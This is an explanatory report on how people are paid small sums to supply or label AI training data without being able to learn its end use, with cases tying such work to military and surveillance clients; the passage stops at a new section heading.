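# Data contributors who cannot know how their data will be used

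## How people are paid to supply AI training data

Training data is the set of examples a machine-learning system learns from, such as photographs of faces, recorded speech, video of hands folding laundry and pages of text. Developers copy much of it from the web. They pay people, mostly small sums, for data the web does not have, such as photographs of one face taken every year for fifteen years or video of a kitchen sink filmed from eye level. An industry of intermediaries recruits these people, collects their data and sells it, and the contributors often cannot find out who bought it.

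### What training data does

A model is the part of an AI system that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into a name or a question into an answer. How it does this depends on the values of many adjustable numbers, called parameters. These values start out close to random, so the output is useless. During training, a computer runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with each example. After millions of these corrections, the model also gives good outputs for inputs that were not among the examples.

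The choice of examples therefore limits what the model can do. Developers of face recognition usually train a model to turn each photo into a list of numbers, correcting it until photos of the same person give similar lists and photos of different people give dissimilar ones. If every example shows people as they look this year, the model will do badly on a passport photo from ten years ago. So developers want old and new photos of the same face, for thousands of faces, and usually only the person pictured has them.

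In collection tasks, people supply new data, such as a selfie or a recorded phone call, while in annotation tasks they label existing data. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) found both on Toloka, a platform for small online jobs. In one task, contributors had to upload a selfie alongside a printed photo of their own face. In another, they had to draw boxes around "human bodies" in a security-camera still of a girls' dance class. In Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), the Kenyan labeller Ephantus Kanyugi describes zooming in on the wounds of dead people and outlining them to help train a system to write autopsy reports.

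Many products need both sorts of work. Memories.ai, a San Francisco start-up, pays people to film manual jobs with a small camera worn on the head, chest or wrist. The company uses software to label the actions and link each description to a moment in the recording, so that a robot developer can search for a hand gripping a cup, for example (Shao 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*). People still have to check the labels where an object hides the fingers or one action runs into the next. The developer must then work out how to adapt the human movements to a robot's body.

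### The route of a selfie

A contributor is a person who supplies or labels data, paid or unpaid. A platform is a company that recruits contributors and passes their work to clients, the organisations that order or buy data from it. The model developer trains a system on the data. Some organisation then deploys the product, which means using it on real people.

*Photo Datasets for Training Automated Online Identity Verification Software Using Facial Recognition*, the platform Clickworker's own account, describes one such order. The client was a software company that wanted to verify people's identities online by their faces. Each contributor had to find 50 to 200 photographs of themselves, about ten per year over five to twenty years. Clickworker checked the sets and sent the flawless ones directly to the client's computers. The order came to more than 300,000 photographs and more than 6,000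 videos. At 50 to 200 photographs per person, the photographs would have come from roughly 1,500 to 6,000 people.

In this case the client and the model developer were the same company. The deployer would be one of its customers, perhaps a bank that builds the face check into its app. But the list of numbers used to match a customer to a passport photo can also be used to look for one face among thousands, since only the comparison changes. The contributor deals with the platform and sees none of this. Companies two or three steps further along decide the end use of the data, meaning what the trained system does and for whom.

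Some sellers offer ready-made datasets. The data company Defined.ai sells *Selfies and Paired ID Photos*, a dataset it is still expanding, in which each picture is labeled with details such as the person's ethnicity, gender, age and country. Defined.ai lists it under facial recognition and identity verification, but also recommends it for reducing bias in face analysis and for detecting emotions in selfies, which a buyer might use to choose what content to show someone. People may upload a selfie and an identity card for a dataset like this before the eventual buyer has thought of a product.

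AlgorithmWatch's *A dollar for your face* reports that contributors could earn 3 to 5 euros for a set of selfies or selfie videos, and slightly more if the pictures had to show ageing. In *Exciting Work-From-Home Opportunity*, the data company Shaip advertises up to $12 for 22 to 24 approved pictures, some of them old photos from the contributor's phone gallery. Shaip describes the work as helping "the next generation of facial recognition AI", which could equally mean a bank's identity checks or searches for faces in a crowd.

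### Tasks and their prices

The journalist Tatiana Dias spent a year in 2023 and 2024 mapping the jobs on offer at platforms such as Appen, OneForma and Telus. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, reports that the listings very often left out the final client and gave only a brief description or a nickname. One Telus project, "Spoofy Doo", paid Egyptians to record videos that imitated security-camera footage. In face recognition, spoofing means fooling a face check with a photo or a mask, so the name may be a clue to the project's purpose, but contributors could only guess. Another project required ten photos and ten five-second videos of the contributor's identity documents, including passports and driving and gun licences, against different backgrounds. A third, in 2024, called for images of children aged "0-17 years old", such as ten videos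 of a child blowing out candles or kicking a ball.

Neon, an app that briefly ranked among the most downloaded in the United States in September 2025, paid users to let it record the calls they made through it, according to heise online's *For AI training*. Malwarebytes' *Neon App pays users to record their phone calls* (2025) quotes the resale terms, under which the recordings would be sold to "AI companies" for "developing, training, testing, and improving machine learning models". These terms identify buyers only by type and cover almost every possible use.

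The newest demand is for video to train robots. The data company Claru pays people to film themselves cleaning, doing laundry and making small repairs, and its *Household Chores Video Capture* (2026) asks for lived-in homes rather than staged ones. The Latin American version asks for the camera to be at forehead or eye level and the hands to be in frame for at least 90 per cent of every clip. micro1's *House Chores Video Assistant* offers $6 an hour for similar work, filmed with a phone on a headband. Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026) describes this work in southern India. Nagireddy Sriramyachandra slices mangoes at home in Chennai for the firm Objectways, with a smartphone strapped to her head and an app that blares "hands not detected" when she drifts out of position. In an Objectways studio, a 21-year-old engineering graduate folds towels in a mock apartment and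 records about 90 four-minute videos a day. The firm changes the wallpaper after several thousand hours of filming to give its clients variety.

| Task | Pay offered | Reported or advertised by |
|---|---|---|
| Video imitating security-camera footage ("Spoofy Doo"), Egypt | $50 | Dias |
| Ten photos and ten videos of one's identity documents | $25 in the United States, $9 in Brazil, $7 in India, Mexico and the Philippines | Dias |
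| Ten videos of a child, in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico | $2 to $20 | Dias |
| 22 to 24 approved selfies and old photos | up to $12 | Shaip |
| Recorded phone calls | 15 to 30 cents a minute, at most $30 a day | heise online |
| Chores filmed by the contributor, United States | $15 an hour | Claru |
| The same, Latin America | $6 an hour | Claru |
| The same, India, Indonesia, the Philippines and Vietnam | $5 an hour | Claru |
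| Chores filmed from the head, Chennai | 250 rupees (just over $2) an hour | Dawn |
| Labelling work, by a Venezuelan in Colombia | 5 to 25 cents a task | Dawn |

An American's passport sells for more than three times as much as an Indian's, and an hour of American housework sells for three times as much as an hour of Vietnamese housework. Skill also raises the price. Dawn found that Outlier, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI, advertised $30 to $50 an hour for experts in subjects such as biology.

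Advertised rates overstate what contributors earn. Claru's Latin American rate covers only accepted footage, and Shaip pays per approved image. Time spent waiting for tasks is also often unpaid. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America survey of 160 data workers in the United States, reports that 66 per cent said they spent at least three hours a week at the computer waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent said they were paid for that time. Respondents' median wage was $15 an hour. Dias puts the average in Brazil below $2 an hour.

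Small sums can be hard for poor people to refuse. The sociologist Paola Tubaro interviewed Venezuelans who took jobs supplying AI training data when the country's minimum wage had fallen to between 3 and 5 dollars a month. One man told her he could earn 5 dollars for half an hour of selfies. Tubaro told AlgorithmWatch that some interviewees disliked handing over personal data, and that those who did it anyway were sometimes the poorest.

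### The companies in between

No public register shows which platforms work for which developers. In March 2026, SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that investigates multinational corporations, tried to identify these relationships from press reports, trade-union statements and the companies' own publications. Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, counts at least 30 intermediaries that supply human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appears to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, though much of the work is done in poorer countries.

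These intermediaries use two business models. Outsourcing firms such as Sama employ or contract workers to deliver a service to a client. Crowdwork platforms such as Clickworker offer tasks to a large pool of people, whom they treat as independent contractors and pay per task, only if the client is satisfied with the result.

The figure of 30 is a minimum, because Silva used only public information, and in 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used. The same report cites a business database that lists almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling. The size of the market is also uncertain. Tech Policy Press cites one firm's estimate of $1.2 billion for 2024, while Dawn cites a different consultancy's estimate of $3.8 billion for the same year.

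Several companies may stand between a contributor and a client. Qanat Consulting Services, a subcontractor of Objectways in Andhra Pradesh, has 2,000 contributors and supplies recordings to about a dozen larger data firms, each with clients of its own. Microsoft hosts a crowdsourcing system that connects to Appen, Clickworker and OneForma, among others, so somebody may register with one company and do the work inside another's software. Reconstructing these chains from the workers' end takes a lot of effort, and *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) supplemented questionnaires and desk research with data that workers obtained by using their legal right to see what a company holds about them.

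The platforms have little power to insist on openness from their clients, even if they want it. A single client can account for 14 to 48 per cent of an intermediary's revenue, Silva found, whereas the big technology companies spread their orders over many suppliers. When Google ended its contract with Appen in 2024, Appen lost about 30 per cent of its revenue.

### Who contributes, and what they can know

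Paid workers sign up to sell data or labels. They know they are making material for AI, and must often sign a non-disclosure agreement that forbids them to discuss it.

Users of a game or an app supply data while using it for something else. Players of the mobile game Pokémon Go, for example, have earned in-game rewards for scanning statues and other landmarks with their phones. Neon's callers fall between the two groups, since they sold recordings of conversations they might have had anyway. The delivery couriers whom DoorDash now pays for chore videos and unscripted conversations in Spanish also fall between them. DoorDash uses that material to evaluate its own models and those of partners, according to Bloomberg Government's *DoorDash's New Paid Gigs Turn Couriers Into AI, Robot Trainers* (2026).

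Volunteers give data to a cause without pay. Many thousands of people have read sentences aloud for Common Voice, a speech collection that the Mozilla Foundation started so that voice technology would work in more languages. They know the project's aim but cannot know who will download the recordings, because the collection is open to all.

Data collection is blind when the people supplying the data cannot learn its end use at the time. Not all paid collection is blind. 404 Media's *Google Contractor Pays Parents $50 to Scan Their Childrens' Faces* reports that Telus offered parents $50 to film their children in hats and sunglasses. Telus said in the project description that it was acting for Google, and Google told reporters that the videos would help it verify users' ages. On Toloka, a quirk of the site let the Bureau's journalists see who had commissioned each task, and two of the clients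 were Russian makers of facial recognition software.

Many contributors fall between these cases and "Spoofy Doo", knowing what technology their data will train but not who will use it. Market vendors in Bengaluru wore cameras for 300 rupees an hour. Newslaundry's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026) reports that the vendors were told their footage would train robots, and several also heard that the robots might one day do their work. "Doesn't feel okay," said Sushmitha, a tailor, who took the money anyway. The vendors were told more than most contributors are, but that information doesn't include whose robots these will be or where they will work. Memories.ai also tells its contributors that they are training robots. It says its customers include three of the five leading AI laboratories but declines to name them, citing non-disclosure agreements.

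Not knowing the client's name may never matter to someone who films a sink full of dishes. It mattered more to the people in Africa who worked through Appen and unknowingly helped a secret unit of the United States military. Both did an ordinary task for ordinary pay, and neither could have known what kind of client they had when they uploaded their work. This raises questions about what happens to such data, what the contributor's agreement is worth, who is responsible for the result, and whether any rule or record could restore the knowledge that the supply chain removes.

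## Why contributors cannot learn the end use

Blind collection has five causes. The client may withhold the end use, the platform may not know it, resale may change it, or nobody may have decided it yet. Once a developer has trained a model, contributors usually cannot trace their data into it. Several causes can apply to the same task, so removing one may leave the contributor no better informed.

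### The client withholds the use

Often someone knows what the data is for but chooses not to tell the people who supply it. One way to hide the purpose is to give projects meaningless names. *AI Is a Lot of Work* (Dzieza, 2023) lists Crab Generation, Whale Segment and Pillbox Bratwurst among the projects on Remotasks, a data-labelling website. Remotasks also has a different name from its owner, Scale AI, whose customers include OpenAI and the United States military. Neither company's website mentioned the other, and most of the annotators Dzieza met did not know of the connection. Scale said it used a separate name because its clients demanded confidentiality.

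Platforms also cut the work into pieces too small to interpret. Victor, a Remotasks annotator in Nairobi, stayed up for 36 hours labelling elbows, knees and heads in photographs of crowds without knowing what the labels were for. They could help a model count passengers at a station or follow one person through a demonstration.

Contributors may not know whom to ask about the end use. The Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), reported by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, describes Ismail, who left Somalia as a child and transcribed Somali recordings for Appen from a refugee camp in Kenya between 2015 and 2018. Appen's software hid the project manager's real name. Ismail and his friends, some of whom did the same work, asked one another what it was for. The recordings gave few clues, since one might be two minutes of talk in a market and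 the next a complaint about security in a city.

Non-disclosure agreements make it harder for contributors to pool such clues. Under Appen's terms, which Dias quotes, contributors must not discuss confidential information in groups or chats outside the company's own channels. For *An AI job boom?*, Yang (2026) interviewed ten data workers in China and Australia. They often could not tell which company they were labelling for, yet had agreed not to disclose anything they saw. A worker named Fuentes told AFP (2025) that a former employer had failed to pay her about $900, but a non-disclosure agreement prevented her from naming the company.

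Non-disclosure agreements can discourage people from talking about anything to do with the job. *How NDAs Became the AI Industry’s Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (Shivakumar and Silliman Bhattacharjee, 2025) reports that when the labour rights group Equidem tried to interview data labellers and content moderators, 75 of the 105 people it approached in Colombia refused, as did 68 of 110 in Kenya. Organisers and union leaders blamed the agreements. This explanation did not come from the people who refused, and some of them may not have wanted to talk to strangers.

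Sometimes a non-disclosure agreement limits what managers can tell contributors. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) describes an Argentine outsourcing company, which it calls Alamo. Its largest client, an e-commerce corporation, wanted a model that could spot forged identity documents. Alamo's workers photographed their own documents and their relatives', then altered some of the pictures to show a false name, address or face. They signed a consent form for the use of their documents, but some were uneasy. A manager told the researchers that the managers had to persuade them that nobody would use the documents for "anything bad". Alamo had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so the managers had to do this without revealing much of the client's plan. The purpose seems to have been harmless, but the workers had to rely on the managers' assurances.

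On the platforms Miceli and Posada studied in Venezuela, contracts, privacy policies and non-disclosure agreements were in English. Many workers read English poorly or not at all, so they could not know exactly what they had promised to keep secret.

This secrecy sometimes fails. Anna, a Texan rating the answers of a chatbot code-named Dolphin, asked it what its purpose was, and it gave her a link to Google DeepMind's website. Several other annotators told Dzieza they had identified their client by asking a chatbot for its company's terms of service. People who upload selfies or transcribe speech can't do this, because they never interact with the system they are helping to train.

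### The platform does not know

Clickworker sells personal data to any company or academic institution, according to Ines Maione, its marketing manager. Maione told AlgorithmWatch in 2023 that clients generally do not want contributors to know who they are. Clickworker itself often does not know which product a model will go into. Tubaro added that machine-learning supply chains are so long that often the client doesn't know either. For instance, a company may sell its face-matching software to other companies that build it into their own products.

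A platform in this position can judge only the order it receives. Clickworker turned down a request for pictures of elderly people in retirement homes, for practical reasons, and Maione said it would refuse to ask for nude pictures. Those decisions depend on what a picture shows or how hard it is to get, so they don't help the platform tell a harmless product from a harmful one when both need the same selfies. Germany's immigration authority had said it used Clickworker to obtain voice recordings for its dialect recognition software. When AlgorithmWatch asked about this, Maione said it was "very possible" that the authority had placed such an order.

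Each intermediary makes the contributor less likely to learn the purpose of the data. The sociologist Antonio Casilli gives an example in WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI*. An American company hires a Chinese platform to recruit workers, the Chinese platform hires a Japanese one, and the Japanese platform hires a Spanish one, which recruits people in France. The finished data goes back to the United States. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) describes similar layers of contractors and brokers in France and, on a smaller scale, in Venezuela, where they handle payments.

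Contributors can remain unaware of the end use even when nobody hides it, because people can do the work without knowing its purpose. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) describes an annotation company that was labelling photographs of damaged cars. Only the founder, Eva, could say anything about the client and its planned product, and her account was vague. Ali, who chose and briefed the annotators, had not asked, because clients' instructions normally contained "all we need" to do the task.

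Appen's managers had a similar problem with more serious work. One former employee, whom the Bureau calls Will, managed teams of Somali contributors and understood the technical aims of their projects, but did not always know why the client wanted the data. On one project Will felt "part of a war somewhere" but could not get further answers, and so could not have told contributors what their data was for.

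Some of this ignorance exists because platforms choose not to ask clients about the end use. A platform could refuse to start work until the client described the product and the kind of organisation that would use it. But a platform that gets much of its revenue from one client risks losing that client by asking, particularly if a competitor will fill the order without asking.

### Resale changes the use

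Even a contributor who knows the first buyer may not know the next one. Neon's users knew who was recording their calls, but not which "AI companies" might end up with the recordings. Platforms usually obtain either ownership of the data or a licence, meaning permission to use it on certain terms. If the licence is transferable, the platform can pass it to another company. If it is sublicensable, the platform can let other companies use the data while continuing to use it itself. If it is irrevocable, the contributor cannot cancel it after discovering who has the data. Data protection law can override such terms for personal data, at least in Europe, but the contributor first has to find out where the data went.

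Appen built a large catalogue of text and speech datasets and sold them to companies developing software to process, translate and transcribe language. It also had military customers. The Bureau's reporters saw a military contract for a database of Somali telephone conversations with transcriptions, the kind of data developers use to build speech recognition systems. The same conversations could help a phone company transcribe voicemail. A contributor who recorded or transcribed a call could not tell from the work which kind of customer would buy it.

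Clickworker's contracts are stricter. Its clients promise to use the personal data only to train their own AI and not to share it. This should prevent resale, but enforcement depends on somebody noticing a breach. Maione said that if a contributor found their picture online, Clickworker would have to sue the client, and that no such case had arisen by 2023. One man told Tubaro that an acquaintance had uploaded selfies, later found his face in an advertisement, and had to contact the website repeatedly to get it removed. Tubaro did not know whether the story was true.

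The promise also has a gap, because it covers the selfies but not the model that a client trains on them. A client could train a face-matching model and sell the software to anyone without sharing any of the selfies.

### Nobody has decided yet

Some companies collect data before they have a buyer for it. Once somebody has paid for a recording, selling another copy costs very little, so a company has good reason to build up a stock and look for customers later. Memories.ai says its contributors recorded more than a million hours of first-person video in one month, and it wants more than 10 million hours by March 2027 (both figures from Shao). Somebody who films herself stocking shelves today may be supplying a robot company that does not exist yet. Pokémon Go players' scans of landmarks were also later used outside the game.

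With general-purpose models, the end use is decided even later. Anna's job was to compare two chatbot answers and pick the better one. Developers use thousands of such choices to train a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, then use its predictions to train the chatbot. This training affects the chatbot's answers on many subjects. Even if DeepMind had told Anna everything it knew about the project, she would not have known whether her choices would help a student with homework or a government department with its files.

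*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) argues that nobody, including the people the data describes, can know what a dataset will reveal until someone analyses it and combines it with other data. Video of a kitchen, bought to teach a robot how to hold a pan, might also show medicines on a shelf or give a fair idea of the household's income. Whether anyone extracts this information depends on tools and other datasets that may not exist when the contributor films the kitchen.

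### Training hides the source

Each training example changes a model's parameters only slightly, so no particular part of the finished model corresponds to one person's selfie. Contributors who suspect a company used their data therefore usually cannot confirm it by examining the product. Researchers have methods for tracing data into models, but these work only under certain conditions.

### What a platform could tell contributors today

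The five causes differ in who, if anyone, knows the end use when the contributor uploads the data.

| Cause | Who knows the end use at upload | What the platform could say then |
|---|---|---|
| The client withholds it | The client, and sometimes the platform | The end use, or at least its category |
| The platform does not know it | The client, or nobody | Who the client is, and that the product is unknown |
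| Resale changes it | Nobody, as regards later buyers | Whether it may resell the data, and to what kinds of buyer |
| Nobody has decided it | Nobody | That the use is open, and which uses the seller rules out |
| Training hides the source | Does not depend on the upload | Whether the buyer must record which data it trains on |

Disclosure alone can solve the problem only when the client is withholding the use. If the platform doesn't know the use, it first has to ask, and the client may have no answer. If nobody has decided on a use, even an honest company can only describe the limits it intends to keep. Resale is a mixed case, because the platform cannot name future buyers at the time of upload but will know who they are when it sells the data. It could tell contributors then if it has kept their contact details, but by that time they have done the work and may have no right to withdraw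 the data.

### The reasons for secrecy

Companies and task designers have several reasons for telling contributors so little, but many of these apply to the client's name or methods, not to the category of use. A useful category would describe both the technology and the kind of organisation that will use it, such as "face recognition for banks" or "speech recognition for military agencies". "Training AI" is too broad to help contributors decide whether to take part.

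Trade secrecy is the most common reason. Dzieza told NPR that annotators get a "ground-level view" of what companies are working on and how they train their systems, and that leaks are hard to stop with so many people involved (Hawaiʻi Public Radio, 2023). Edwin Chen, chief executive of the data company Surge AI, also attributed his company's secrecy to clients' demands for confidentiality.

Clients have good reason to protect their labelling instructions from competitors. When Dzieza took a job labelling clothes in photographs, the job came with 43 printed pages of instructions, which a competitor might well have found useful, and Dzieza could read them all. A client that shows a stranger its detailed labelling rules reveals little more by adding that the labels are for a shopping app. Memories.ai tells contributors that their videos will train robots but keeps its customers' names confidential,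 and customers keep buying. The case for withholding the end use is stronger when very few companies could have placed the order, because even the category of use might then identify the client or reveal an unannounced product.

Clickworker gave AlgorithmWatch a more practical reason. If contributors knew who the clients were, Maione said, it would be "total chaos", with clients "getting questions from thousands of people" about missing payments and tasks that did not work. Disclosing only the category would avoid this, since contributors would have no new company to write to. Even if they knew the client's name, they could still send questions to Clickworker, which says it handles everything on the client's behalf.

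Some of those questions would be requests to delete personal data, which contributors in the European Union have a legal right to make. Avoiding such requests is not a good reason for a client to stay anonymous. Jamael Jacob, a Philippine data protection lawyer, pointed out that if a client suffers a data breach, contributors who have never heard of the client will not know that the breach concerns them.

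Some researchers worry that telling people more about a task may change their answers. For *Locating Risk* (2025), Qian, Shaw and colleagues interviewed 23 people who design tasks for crowdworkers. The interviews were about whether to warn workers of distressing material, not whether to tell them the end use, but the same reasoning applies. One designer, who asked people to label bias in job advertisements, feared that too much detail would influence the labels. Another used deliberately vague wording and told people that the task was about their opinions of a computer system. Others thought that openness improved the data, because workers who felt prepared gave fuller answers and trusted the task's designer.

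*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) reviews evidence that annotators judge the same material differently depending on what they are told about how their labels will be used. Knowing the use may lead to better labels. For example, an annotator who knew that the label "hateful" would help to ban a message's author might reserve it for worse messages than they otherwise would, and those labels would suit the system better. The same paper cites 2023 research in which over two-thirds of annotators believed that knowing the purpose of a task would help them.

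In some annotation projects, disclosing even the category of end use may bias contributors' labels. The platform could instead tell them after they finish labeling and let them withdraw their work with full pay. Bias is a much weaker reason for withholding the end use in most collection tasks, because knowing that a photograph is for a bank or a police force does not change the contributor's face or passport.

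Two designers whom Qian and colleagues interviewed also said that extensive screening or disclosure could shrink the pool of workers and delay the project. This is probably a strong commercial reason for saying little about end use too, but it is the weakest justification, because it amounts to keeping people uninformed in case they say no. Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labellers Association in Kenya, told the Bureau that workers sometimes discover only afterwards that a project endangers other people or conflicts with their morals, and then blame themselves.

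Classified work has the best claim to secrecy. When the reporters investigating Appen sent freedom of information requests to American military units, one returned 720 fully redacted pages. Even the category of use may give something away, since anyone who reads "Speech recognition in Somali for a military agency" learns whose conversations the military wants to understand. Scale AI has advertised annotation jobs for people with security clearance, which Dzieza notes are presumably for training military systems. Hiring cleared workers is harder for languages such as Somali, for which Appen looked for speakers among the diaspora in Kenya.

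A platform can still state on its sign-up page that it sells to military agencies, without describing any project, and let people exclude their work from those sales. Ismail would not have learned from such a notice what the recordings were for, but he would have known that a military customer was possible.

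## Ordinary tasks that served military and surveillance clients

Reporters, and in one case a contributor, have linked ordinary-looking tasks to military agencies, makers of surveillance software and a defence contractor. They could usually identify the client but could rarely show that a particular person's work ended up in a specific product.

### Appen and Somali speech

Neither Ismail nor the reporters who interviewed him learned who wanted his transcriptions. But the reporters saw contracts worth $17 million that American military agencies had awarded to Appen between 2005 and 2020 for language projects, according to the Pulitzer Center.

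Two of the contracts mention Somali, one for the database of telephone conversations and the other for Air Force research on "speech and audio exploitation technologies". Developers of speech recognition need many hours of recordings with accurate transcripts, and few existed in Somali. International sanctions made it too difficult to recruit and pay people in Somalia to make them, so Appen turned to Kenya, where almost 3 million Somalis live, more than 300,000 of them in refugee camps.

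Other work was closer to military operations. Between 2015 and 2017, Appen had three subcontracts to supply language files for a project called "tactical language interpreter", valued at $287,500. One subcontract mentions the Rivet Joint, a spy plane that can intercept communications from 150 miles away. The reporters found only one other reference to the interpreter, in a veterans' newsletter that described an AI system for processing voice data.

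Appen sold language data to the military, but nobody has shown that Ismail or any other named contributor worked on that data. The reporters do not know whether the Rivet Joint files helped to process intercepted speech, test a new capability or train the crew. They found nothing connecting the two Somali contracts with the plane. Nine former Appen managers told them the company closely guarded the details of its military projects. Appen did not respond to requests for comment.

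Hassan, who also worked on Somali projects, said that contributors received instructions for the task but were not told where the data was going. This matters more for Somali than for most languages because American forces have fought in Somalia since at least 2007 and have killed between 93 and 170 civilians there, according to the monitoring group Airwars. A refugee in Kenya may have relatives among the people whose conversations the military wants to understand.

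### Toloka and the Moscow cameras

Toloka's contributors often knew the client's name, which Appen's did not. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* describes tasks that the platform had hosted since at least 2019 for two Russian companies, NTechLab and Tevian. One task paid $0.50 for five photos of the contributor's own face and asked for people of African, Latino or Asian heritage. Facial recognition usually does worse on non-white faces, partly because datasets contain too few of them, so a developer trying to make its product fairer could have posted the same task.

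Other contributors labelled video from Moscow's street cameras. Neither they nor the people filmed knew where the images were going. The Pulitzer Center's *How Your Data Ends Up in AI Training Sets* (2024) describes a clip of a man slipping on the ice beside a playground, which contributors had to label as "runs", "rides a bike" or "another action". One of them posted the clip on YouTube, where the reporter Niamh McIntyre found it and matched the playground to one in a Russian news item about NTechLab. Another frame showed a legible number plate.

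Both companies supply software to Moscow's surveillance system, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. In July 2023 the European Union sanctioned them for their part in the detention of protesters. After the opposition leader Alexei Navalny died in prison in February 2024, the authorities detained at least 19 people whom the cameras had identified at commemorations, according to the Russian human rights group OVD-Info. Julia Scherbakova told McIntyre that police stopped her on the way to her daughter's nursery and accused her of attending an earlier protest for Navalny. She says they had the wrong person (Pulitzer Center, *How I Investigated the Gig Work Feeding the Global Surveillance Industry*, 2024).

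The client's name did little to warn contributors of this. A person in Pakistan who saw "NTechLab" above a task would have had to look the company up, find out who its customers were and guess which of them would get the improved software, all for a task that paid a few cents. Santosh, an Indian contributor who had worked on NTechLab's tasks, was alarmed to hear that they might have helped political surveillance. Not everybody saw a name. Laura, a South African who made about $7 in two months, told the newspaper The Continent that contributors did not learn who the clients were (*Toloka gig workers train AIs* (2024)). Both would have learned more from a description such as "face recognition for city police cameras" than from the client's name.

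Contributors produced training data for companies that equipped Moscow's cameras, but the evidence does not show that any particular photo or label improved the version of the software that the police used. NTechLab told Reuters in 2023 that the Moscow metro no longer used its software and that its customers manage the software independently. It would not comment on the rest of the city.

Toloka's reply to the Bureau mostly concerned sanctions. Contributors had posted recordings of an NTechLab task in September 2023, two months after the European Union imposed sanctions, and one recording showed that month's headlines. Toloka said that its Russian subsidiary held the contracts, that the volume of work was "immaterial", and that none of its Swiss, EU or American entities had served the two companies or received money from them. It also said that it does not work with companies that use it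 for unethical purposes. These statements do not explain why contributors knew so little about what they were doing.

### The same label in a car and in a police camera

Toloka also found contributors for makers of self-driving cars, and some of the work would have looked much the same. When an annotator draws a box around a body, the computer stores four numbers for the box's position and size, along with a label such as "person". The developer then trains a model to predict those numbers for new pictures. A car's software uses the predicted box to locate a pedestrian and determine whether to brake. The software for a camera connected to a watchlist crops the picture to the box, looks for a face and compares it with the faces of wanted people.

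The four numbers and the word are the same in both cases. Data like this is dual-use, meaning it serves harmless and harmful ends equally well. Annotators who refused every task that could help surveillance would therefore have to refuse a large share of ordinary annotation work, including work that makes cars safer.

Contributors sometimes get a clue from the height of the camera. A model works best on images like those it trained on, so a car maker wants street scenes from windscreen height and a surveillance company wants them from the top of a lamp post. But the clue is unreliable because shops and railway stations also have cameras near the ceiling.

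Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues measured how often research on computer vision, the automatic interpretation of images, contributes to surveillance. Their 2025 study in *Nature* covers more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer-vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. The number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s, according to the press release in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* The researchers also annotated a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents by hand, as Kalluri told 404 Media when an earlier version came out. They found that 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about humans.

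Scimex's headline says that most computer-vision research is "for spying on people", which goes further than these figures do, because software that detects pedestrians for a car also extracts data about humans. The study sampled papers cited by patents, which may not be typical of the field, and many patents never become products. Some of the fivefold rise may reflect growth in the field as a whole, since the conference also grew over those decades. Because the study follows research papers, it cannot show how many paid contributors ended up working for surveillance companies. It does show that finding and analysing people is a normal aim of computer vision, so somebody who spends a day drawing boxes around bodies has reason to see surveillance as a realistic possibility.

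### Images from above

Aerial and satellite images are dual-use as well. Project Maven was a Pentagon programme to help analysts sort through thousands of hours of drone video and choose targets. The Intercept (2019) obtained emails about Google's part in it. In October 2017 Google sent overhead images, with labelling instructions, to the crowdwork company CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight. CrowdFlower's contributors marked the objects in the images so that Google's software could learn to tell them apart. The Pentagon wanted analysts to be able to click on a building and see the people and vehicles associated with it.

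Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed that the company had worked on Maven. He said that the contributors did not know they were working for Google or for the military, and that most clients chose to stay anonymous. The company did similar labelling for driverless cars. One former contributor said that people were usually told the reason for a task, such as helping machines to recognise a certain product, but not the name of the company receiving the data. Toloka's contributors had often been told the name but not the reason, and neither group could work out the end use from what they were told.

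Google's own employees did know about Maven, and their protests and several resignations led the company to say it would not renew the contract. In 2026, however, Google agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", although nearly 600 employees had signed a letter against it, Fortune (2026) reports. Even so, the employees could object while the decision was still open. Pleskow had heard of no complaints from Figure Eight's contributors after the news about Maven broke. They may not have minded, or they may never have realised they had taken part. When The Intercept asked whether contributors were still working on Maven, Google referred the question to Figure Eight, which did not answer.

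One contributor, Krystal Kauffman, did notice that her tasks had changed. She had studied geology, and in 2015 she signed up to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site where clients post their own tasks. A client called GeoHIVE paid people to find things in satellite and aerial photographs. Kauffman (2026) recalls in *Done Data Work?* that the targets at first were nesting cranes, whales and tortoises in the Galápagos Islands. Several years later the instructions asked for "border crossings". The examples were footpaths and single tyre tracks in a desert, and the task did not name the country or give a reason. GeoHIVE paid between 25 and 65 cents for a set of 10 to 15 images.

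Kauffman did a few sets, then stopped taking GeoHIVE's work and, like other contributors, started looking into the client. GeoHIVE belonged to Maxar Intelligence, a satellite-imagery company now called Vantor. Maxar had contracts from 2019 and 2020 with the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense, and in 2022 it signed a $202 million contract to serve nine government agencies.

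Those contracts make it plausible that the labels helped the government catch people crossing a border, as Kauffman fears, but they do not connect this task with any agency. Kauffman accepts that the project may have been good. The essay is a personal account and includes no reply from the company. It also shows that contributors need luck to notice such uses, since Kauffman noticed because the target had an alarming name. If the instructions had said "paths", the labels would have been just as useful to the client, and the task might have seemed as innocent as the whale task.

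### Errands for Premise

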